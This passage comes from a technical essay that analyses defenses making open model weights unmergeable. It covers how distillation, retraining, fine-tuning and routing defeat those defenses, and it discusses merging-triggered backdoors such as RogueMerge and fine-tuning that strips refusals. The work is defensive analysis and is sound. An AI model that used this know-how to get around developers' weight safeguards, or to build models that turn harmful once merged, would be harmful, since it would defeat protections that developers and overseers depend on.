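| Task arithmetic, no recovery | 48.3% | 23.1% | 13.4% (cars) | 39.5% (aircraft) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.9% | 45.5% | 34.5% (cars) | 52.6% (house numbers) |
| ProDistill | 73.8% | 49.2% | 20.4% (traffic signs) | 70.7% (textures) |

On average, Trap² held up well. Fine-tuning brought the protected merge only three points above the base model, and ProDistill brought it less than seven above. But ProDistill almost completely overcame the protection on the texture adapter, where it finished three points below the undefended result, so a developer can't assume that the average applies to their own adapter.

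ProDistill also provides partial evidence on whether separate coefficients would defeat Trap², since it can keep the protected adapter at full strength while weakening the others. By choosing the coefficients, it can also give any value to a weight that at least one adapter changes, so it can reach every setting that fine-tuning the same weights could reach. A good merge is therefore still possible under Trap², but harder to find from 64 images per task.

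That is very little data. The car dataset has 196 classes, so 64 images can cover at most a third of them. Results with 1,000 images per task, or with much longer training, could be quite different. The tests also omit a useful comparison with the base model fine-tuned on the same 512 images. If that model scored above 45.5 percent, the free-rider would do better to discard the broken merge, and the protected adapter would have contributed nothing. If it scored lower, the free-rider would have gained some of the protected skill.

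The retraining attack on MergeGuard had similarly uneven results. In the figures from *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, the retrained model came within about 11 points of an undefended merge on scenes, cars, aerial scenes and textures. On aerial scenes it reached 76.6 percent, compared with the base model's 71.3. Traffic signs and handwritten digits stayed below 15 percent and account for most of the remaining gap in the average. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that retraining on limited data leaves the merged model at least 20 percent below an undefended merge on every task.

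### Distilling a mergeable copy

Distillation avoids merging the protected weights. Wei and colleagues describe how a free-rider could use it against PaRaMS. The free-rider collects unlabeled examples of the protected task, runs the protected model on them, and fine-tunes the public base model on the resulting answers. The copy learns the protected skill, but its weights have never been shuffled or rescaled, so it merges like any other fine-tuned model.

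Wei and colleagues tried this on the house-number model, using the version of PaRaMS that also deletes a tenth of the weights. Merging a distilled copy gave 82.27 percent accuracy, compared with 7.01 percent for the protected model and 84.13 percent for an undefended one. Distillation recovered almost 98 percent of the accuracy lost to the defense. This is one test on one task, but there is a general reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

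Write f(x, θ′) for the protected model's output on an input x, and φ for the weights of the copy. Distillation looks for the φ that minimizes

average over x of the difference between f(x, φ) and f(x, θ′)

A function-preserving defense guarantees that f(x, θ′) = f(x, θ) for every input x, where θ is the original model and θ′ is the protected one. Distilling from the protected model therefore trains the copy exactly as distilling from the original would, even if the defense uses a larger shuffle or a more complicated secret matrix. MergeGuard and Trap² don't preserve the outputs exactly, but their protected models remain accurate enough to provide good labels. Wei and colleagues themselves expect distillation to bypass every defense that keeps the model useful on its own.

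A distilled copy learns only from the inputs the free-rider chooses, so it may miss skills they didn't think to ask about. Choosing the inputs can also help the free-rider, because someone who wants a chat model's knowledge without its refusals can leave out every question it declines to answer.

Wei and colleagues reply that the distillation attack is impractical because it takes longer than training a new model. On their workstation with one professional graphics card, distillation took an average of 3.82 hours for ViT-B/32 and 11.42 hours for ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning from the base model took 2.57 and 7.83 hours. They conclude that a reasonable free-rider would train their own model.

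That comparison includes computing time but not the work of labeling data. Training a new model requires labeled examples, but distillation can use unlabeled ones because the protected model supplies the answers. A free-rider with unlabeled medical scans would accept a few extra hours of computing to avoid months of labeling by experts. According to the paper's appendix, distillation needs the developer's private training data, but the procedure in the main text requires only unlabeled data of the same kind. Street photographs would probably be enough to distill a model that reads house numbers.

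The extra hours may not be necessary either. Wei and colleagues' distillation took almost 50 percent longer than fine-tuning, which suggests that they ran the protected model again at every training step. A free-rider could instead run it once over the whole dataset and save the answers. Because a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model once, this would add less than 1 percent to the computation for the 50 passes over the data that they used. Distillation could then finish in about the time that ordinary fine-tuning takes.

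Training an adapter takes even less compute. In Jang and colleagues' timing tests, unprotected ViT-B/32 adapters took 21 to 65 minutes on one graphics card to reach their target accuracy. The house-number adapter took the longest and reached about 96 percent accuracy on validation images. Those adapters learned from true labels, but learning from a good model's answers should take about as long. Ordinary adapters merged poorly in the same experiments, so a free-rider might prefer to train a full copy.

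All of these times are for small image models. For a language model, the free-rider has to generate whole answers, one token at a time, and then fine-tune billions of weights. MergeBarrier might make this slightly more expensive because its polynomial layers need more computation per token. But developers of specialist language models already work this way. Two of the three models in MergeBarrier's tests, WizardLM and the Code Alpaca model, were trained on instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's models. Distillation at that scale was affordable for small teams in 2023.

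The threat model is also hard to reconcile with the reply. It assumes that the free-rider has a fine-tuned model of their own but lacks the means to fine-tune another. That fits someone who has downloaded both models and owns no suitable hardware, but not a company that trained its own model and wants to add a competitor's skill.

Of the papers that introduced PaRaMS, MergeBarrier, MergeGuard and Trap², only the PaRaMS paper tests distillation into a fresh copy of the base model. ProDistill, despite its name, is a different attack, because it still builds the merged model from the protected update. A Trap² adapter is fragile at strengths other than full strength, but a free-rider who distills it at full strength copies only the answers it gives there. There is no obvious reason for the copy to inherit the fragility, but it would be easy and worthwhile to test this.

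### Training the protected model on a second task

A free-rider who is able to do some training may not need to merge anything. They can take the protected model, which already has the skill they want, and fine-tune it on their own task. This would give them one model with both skills, which was the purpose of merging.

Fine-tuning avoids the large jump in weight space that breaks a merge. It moves the weights a little at a time and measures the loss at each step, so it can stay within the protected model's loss basin.

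Function-preserving defenses do not stop a free-rider who freezes the attention weights and trains only the feed-forward layers. With PaRaMS or MergeLock, every attention layer gives the same output as in the undefended model, so each feed-forward neuron receives the same training signal. Shuffling changes a neuron's position but not its update. As long as the defense preserves the outputs exactly, the trained model will behave as it would have without the defense, apart from rounding errors.

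Training the attention weights too is less straightforward. If PaRaMS multiplies a query weight w by a factor a, the training signal for the published weight is a times weaker, and each change to the published weight is worth a times less in terms of the original. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η and training signal g is therefore equivalent to

w → w − (η/a²) × g

The matching key weight, which PaRaMS divides by a, learns a² times faster than usual. With a = 10, the query learns 100 times slower than usual and the key 100 times faster. The common optimizer Adam adjusts for the strength of the signal, which reduces both factors to 10. This mismatch could make training unstable, and MergeLock's matrices create similar imbalances in many directions at once. MergeBarrier's rotations avoid this because they leave all lengths unchanged. A free-rider could avoid the problem by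 freezing the attention weights or, without needing the base model, by rescaling each query and its key to similar sizes.

The bigger difficulty is that a network trained only on cars may gradually lose its ability to read house numbers. A standard remedy is to record the protected model's answers to some unlabeled house-number images before training starts, then mix those examples in with the new ones. If the free-rider has a specialist model for the second task, that model can supply the remaining labels. The procedure would take about as much compute as one ordinary fine-tuning run on the combined data.

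None of the papers on PaRaMS, MergeBarrier, MergeGuard and Trap² tests further training of the protected model. MergeGuard's protected weights contain nothing that would obviously interfere with it. Trap² is harder to predict because its training objective rewards high loss when the adapter is applied at strengths only 5 percent away from normal. The region in which the adapter works may therefore be narrow, and learning a second task could push the weights out of it. Small training steps and a mixture of old and new examples would help, but might slow learning.

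### Keeping the models separate

The free-rider can also leave every model unchanged and add a router, a component that sends each input to the model suited to it. It would send a photograph of a car to the car model and one of a house number to the house-number model. The router doesn't combine the models' weights, so a defense against merging has no effect.

Routing can be more accurate than merging because each specialist keeps its full standalone accuracy. The eight Trap² adapters for ViT-B/32 averaged 88.1 percent on their own tasks. If a router picked the right adapter 90 percent of the time, and every wrong choice led to a wrong answer, overall accuracy would be about

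0.90 × 88.1% = 79.3%

That is higher than the 73.8 percent that ProDistill achieved by merging eight unprotected adapters. The calculation assumes that the router makes no more mistakes on easy images than on hard ones. But distinguishing satellite images from traffic signs is not hard, and a person using the models could often pick the right one themselves.

The main drawback of routing is memory. Two full models take up twice as much space as one merged model, although only one has to run for each input. Adapters need much less extra memory. A rank-16 adapter for the attention layers of ViT-B/32 has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with roughly 88 million in the image network itself. All eight adapters would add only about 11 percent, and the computer could switch between them while keeping a single copy of the base model. Trap², the only one of these defenses designed for adapters,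 therefore protects the kind of release for which routing requires the least extra memory.

A router chooses between skills but doesn't blend them. It couldn't match the merged Stable Diffusion models in the PaRaMS tests, which combined subjects from two models in a single picture. It also wouldn't help much with a question that requires two specialties in the same step of reasoning. Language models can partly get around this limit by exchanging text. A general model can break up a problem, send the mathematics to one specialist and the programming to another, and assemble their answers. This is slower than using one merged model, but every part works as its developer intended.

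The papers on PaRaMS, MergeBarrier, MergeGuard and Trap² don't test routing either. They claim only to stop people from combining weights. That may be enough for a developer who wants to deny a rival the memory savings of a merged model, but it won't be enough for one who wants to keep two abilities from being used together.

### Safeguards in open weights

Unmergeability is one of the restrictions that developers have tried to build into weights anyone can download and change. The best studied is refusal in language models, which fine-tuning usually removes with little effort. A small set of harmful examples is often enough, and even training on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

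Researchers have tried to make such safeguards more durable by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training. The resulting models tend to resist attacks similar to the simulated ones, but often fail when someone changes the learning rate, the data or the number of training steps. This is a reason to be cautious about the recovery tests on Trap², which used only one amount of data. Trap² might not fail in the same way, because repairing a merge is a different task from removing a refusal.

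Removing dangerous material from the original training data has held up longer against fine-tuning. An attacker then has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. Enough fine-tuning can still teach it, and a user can sometimes supply the missing information in a prompt. The developer of an unmergeable model can't leave out the training data for the skill they want to protect, because the published model has to have that skill.

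## Whether unmergeable weights could keep released narrow models narrow

A developer might want to publish specialized models, such as one that reads X-rays for hospitals or one that inspects welds for factories, while keeping its general models closed. But anyone could merge the published models into a more general one. Unmergeable weights might prevent this and keep the models as narrow as they were on release.

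Most of the papers that propose these defenses are about commercial theft, but *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* raises the broader concern. Jang and colleagues describe a "governance gap" in which anyone can recombine public updates into mixtures that aren't bound by the safety, licensing or task restrictions on each part. They don't propose a release policy or test one in their experiments.

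### The case for the policy

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already published. Any restriction on merging must therefore either be built into the weights before release or depend on people obeying a license.

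Licenses are a poor way to keep released narrow models narrow, while a defense in the weights works even on people who never read the license. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of cases where an application used a model, its developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licenses written specifically for machine-learning models, which can ban uses such as surveillance, survived the step from model to application only 4.2 percent of the time. Terms also loosen when people build one model from another. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), people who relicense models derived from Google's Gemma most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack the Gemma license's bans on certain uses and its requirement that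 users pass its terms on.

The policy looks most promising when one developer controls all the relevant specialist models and has trained them on data that nobody else has. Suppose a company fine-tunes one model on its private records of chemical reactions and another on private logs from an automated laboratory. It considers each model safe to publish but thinks a model with both skills would be unsafe. No other publisher has to cooperate, and no rival offers a substitute. Merge resistance would then block the quickest way to combine the two, although someone could still distill the models or run them side by side.

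### How much merging adds to a language model

The policy is worth more if merging would otherwise produce much stronger models. Recent evidence on language models suggests that it often doesn't.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models with three to eight billion weights and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of these versions and ran the results on 16 standard tests. With the task arithmetic method, only about half of the merged pairs beat their base model, and the average change was almost zero. Merging all 12 versions raised the average score by about one point. The other five methods mostly did no better. However, these tests measure general ability, so they don't show how much of each version's specialist skill survived.

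In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) looked at specialist skills more directly. Seven of their 22 merges scored far below the base model, and six of those seven combined public specialist models. They studied one pair closely, a mathematics model and a programming model built on Qwen2.5-7B. MATH-500 is a set of hard mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

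| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8% | 53.6% | 34.1% | 56.2% |
| Programming specialist | 82.4% | 41.4% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| Merged, task arithmetic | 23.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Merged, TIES | 65.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 43.0% |
| Merged, PRISM | 82.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% | 62.8% |

PRISM is the group's own method. It averages the task vectors, then shrinks the result, by more in layers where the specialists disagree more. Even this merge was no better than the programming specialist on any of the four tests, so a free-rider would have been better off just downloading that model. All the methods used the same merging coefficient, and tuning it might have helped the weaker ones.

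Older results were more encouraging for free-riders. In the MergeBarrier tests, an undefended merge of two LLaMA-2 models solved slightly more GSM8K problems than the mathematics specialist alone. Heavier training may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues trained one model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and their measure of disagreement between the two grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Further training at a higher learning rate made each model better at its own subject but ruined the plain average of the two. A heavily trained specialist may therefore resist simple merging even without a defense.

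Merging methods are improving, though. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that merging a model trained for step-by-step reasoning with a specialist typically damages both abilities, and proposes a method that avoids this. Some companies also use merging to build production models, where they control all the parts and can train them to fit together. Merges between public models currently work poorly, which is a reason to expect little from blocking them now, but they may improve.

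### Whether the specialists are narrow to begin with

The programming specialist in the table solves 82.4 percent of the GSM8K problems, almost as many as the mathematics specialist. Fine-tuning adds a specialty to a general model and usually leaves most of its other abilities in place. If a developer fine-tuned its closed general model into a chemistry specialist and published the weights, it would also be publishing much of the general model. Merge resistance can't correct this, because it affects only what people can add to a model.

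A developer could make a model truly narrow by removing whole subjects from its original training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered out text about biological hazards. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering works better for whole areas of science or engineering than for simple tendencies such as toxicity.

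But merge resistance adds little to a model made this way. If the developer trained it from scratch, it shares no base with outside biology models, so ordinary merging with them would probably fail anyway. Someone could fine-tune a copy on biology and merge it with another specialist from the same family, but anyone able to do that could simply fine-tune the specialist on biology.

A developer might instead keep the base model private, so that free-riders have nothing to compare the protected weights with. This would help less if the developer publishes two specialists from the same base, because their weights are nearly equal before PaRaMS or MergeLock disguises them. A free-rider could treat one protected model as the reference, align the other to it by least squares and neuron matching, and average the two. The average would still carry the first model's disguise, which cancels inside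 the network as before. The alignment would lose some of what fine-tuning added, as it does with a public base. There seems to be no published test of this attack, and it wouldn't work on MergeGuard or Trap², which don't rely on a disguise.

### Who would have to take part

Protecting one of two models is usually enough to ruin a merge between them, but a free-rider can look for a pair in which neither is protected. Suppose the public can download three comparable mathematics models and four comparable biology models, and two of the mathematics publishers and three of the biology publishers protect theirs. Only one of the 12 possible pairs is then unprotected, but the free-rider needs only one. To prevent the combination, every publisher in at least one of the two fields would have to protect its models, and unprotected versions that people have already downloaded would stay in circulation.

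The free-rider may not need to merge anything if an open general model already has both skills. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biology knowledge on which gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models. Open models from two Chinese developers did about as well. Merge resistance could keep a combination of skills out of reach only until open general models caught up. A delay of several months might still be worthwhile for a dangerous skill, but the policy can't keep general ability out of reach while other developers release open models that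 have it.

The policy also depends on the opponent lacking the resources to train a model, as the usual threat model assumes. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Such groups could also afford to distill a protected model. Small models are cheap to fine-tune as well as to run, so the assumption best fits someone who can run a fairly large model but can't train one.

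Tse and colleagues also warn that a single modified copy can put a model without safeguards in the hands of many users, and a repaired copy of an unmergeable model could spread the same way. Casper and colleagues argue that defenses against harmful fine-tuning can at best make it "sufficiently onerous." PaRaMS and MergeLock don't make merging even that hard, because undoing them takes little computing and no training data. MergeGuard and Trap² take more work to undo, at least with the attacks tried so far.

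### What merging does to safety training

Merging can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't always. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes a test of all ten pairings of five task-specific models. The merged models complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested a harder case by fine-tuning one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful medical requests are. The first copy refused 88.0 percent of attempts to trick it into complying, and the second refused 0.8 percent. Merges with equal shares of both refused between 81 and 85 percent, depending on the method, but almost completely lost the ability to grade harm, with accuracy falling from 77.0 percent to at most 12.9 percent.

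The refusal model had been trained on far more data, and its task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. When the researchers retrained it on a smaller sample, it refused 77.0 percent of attempts before merging, 58.8 percent after plain averaging and 29.2 percent after a merge that used DARE and TIES. So how well refusals survive seems to depend on the relative size of the updates and on the merging method. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, in which one badly behaved model was enough to compromise a merge with well-behaved ones.

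*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a chat model back toward its public base creates no new danger, because anyone can already download the base. In tests on two model families, safety on a toxicity test fell to about the base model's level as the base's share of the merge grew, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The argument is reasonable for that kind of merge, but it doesn't cover merging two specialist models that have each learned something the base lacks, which is what a policy on narrow models is meant to prevent.

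Few people need to merge models to remove refusals, so merge resistance would do little to preserve them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The stronger safety argument is that merge resistance could stop people from combining models whose knowledge is dangerous together, but none of these experiments tested such a combination.

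### What legitimate users would lose

Merges are a small part of how people reuse models. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, found that merges made up 4 percent of the links between models on Hugging Face, compared with 50 percent for fine-tuned models and 33 percent for adapters. But disguising a model's weights can also interfere with adapters. If someone adds an adapter made for the base model to a specialist protected by PaRaMS or MergeLock, the adapter's changes no longer line up with the weights they were meant to adjust. Users could train a new adapter for the protected model, but they couldn't reuse the many already made for the base model.

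Merging also has safety uses. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes safety alignment among merging's main applications, and some researchers merge models to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxic output by subtracting a task vector, a method that would also fail if a disguise made up most of that vector.

Tse and colleagues count independent auditing among the main benefits of open weights. Auditors who only run a protected model would lose almost nothing, because its outputs barely change. Auditors who study how fine-tuning changed the weights would have more trouble. They usually start by subtracting the base model, and with PaRaMS or MergeLock the difference would consist mostly of the changes that block merging. Guo and colleagues' attack could remove those changes, but it also discards part of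 the task vector, which is what the auditor wants to study.

The effect on accountability is mixed. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* argues that unauthorized merging undermines accountability by obscuring who made what. But someone who has copied a model could also hide its origin by shuffling its neurons, which would make simple comparisons of weights useless as evidence of copying.

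### Merging by permission

Some developers would willingly let others merge their models on certain terms, and creators of image models already write such terms. One model card on Hugging Face has a table of permissions with separate entries for sharing merges and for releasing them under different terms. A license in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of license texts, counts merged models as derivatives, along with fine-tuned and distilled ones.

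The terms can be hard to interpret. In *About the Permission of Fine-tune Models*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user called 4BEraser asked whether a fine-tuned version of the image model Animagine XL counted as a merge, since the license required merges to keep the same permissions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Software developers mostly agree on what it means to modify or link a program, but the derivatives of a model might include distilled copies or even the model's outputs. Hubs also can't easily enforce the terms. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, has told users that it can't see every upload's licensing history and that creators are responsible for complying.

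A developer could combine such terms with merge resistance by releasing two versions. Everyone could download the unmergeable one, and partners who signed a contract would get the original or a key that restores it. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that rights holders who need their terms followed use contracts or gated access. Li and colleagues object that keys are hard to manage in an open release, but keys for a short list of known partners should be manageable. Trap² has no key, and Jang and colleagues leave merging by permission outside the scope of their work, so the developer would have to train a second, ordinary adapter for partners.

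The partners' version could even merge better than an ordinary model. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) kept a house-number model at full strength and added the task vectors of seven other image models, which cut its accuracy from 97.6 to 41.0 percent. They then used unlabeled images to retrain the seven to keep their own skills but otherwise behave like the base model. Adding those versions instead left accuracy at 94.9 percent. A free-rider with some computing power could prepare their own models this way before adding them to one protected by MergeGuard or Trap². Those defenses haven't been tested against models prepared this way.

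Two versions would suit a company that sells merging rights. They would do less for safety, since any partner could leak the mergeable weights.

### The likeness to poisoned models

Some attackers also design models to do harm once merged. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that one malicious model can compromise a merged language model, for example by making it much easier to trick into harmful answers. Like Trap², RogueMerge simulates merging during training by applying the update at randomly chosen strengths. But Trap² trains for poor performance, while RogueMerge trains for a particular harmful behavior and tries to keep the merged model useful.

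By default, a RogueMerge model also misbehaves before merging, so careful testing could expose it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies something more similar to unmergeable weights, a model that behaves harmfully only after someone merges it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) examines how hidden components can undermine a merged model's safety training.

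A merge that produces gibberish is less dangerous than one that works well and hides a harmful behavior. But a hub that screened uploads by test-merging them might flag both kinds of model. If unlabeled protected models became common, a sharp change after merging would be a less reliable sign of sabotage.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a protection like theirs to disrupt other people's merging, so they encourage clear labels and usage guidelines, such as a README file marking the model for standalone use. But a README may not be copied along with the weights, and publishers often leave out optional information. Only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in the site's metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label*. A standard "do not merge" field that merging software checked automatically would be more useful. It would also discourage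 many of the casual users PaRaMS and MergeLock might stop, without altering the weights.

### Adoption

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory or model hub appears to have announced that it uses merge resistance, though a company could be using it without saying so. No license or official guidance appears to require or recommend it.

Recent work on the risks of open models concentrates on fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues' lists of misuse and accident risks mention fine-tuning repeatedly but never merging. Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards for open models into five categories: curating training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing where they came from. Merge resistance would fit best under training models to resist tampering, where existing methods are still weak. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that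 the best tamper-resistant methods for removing knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.
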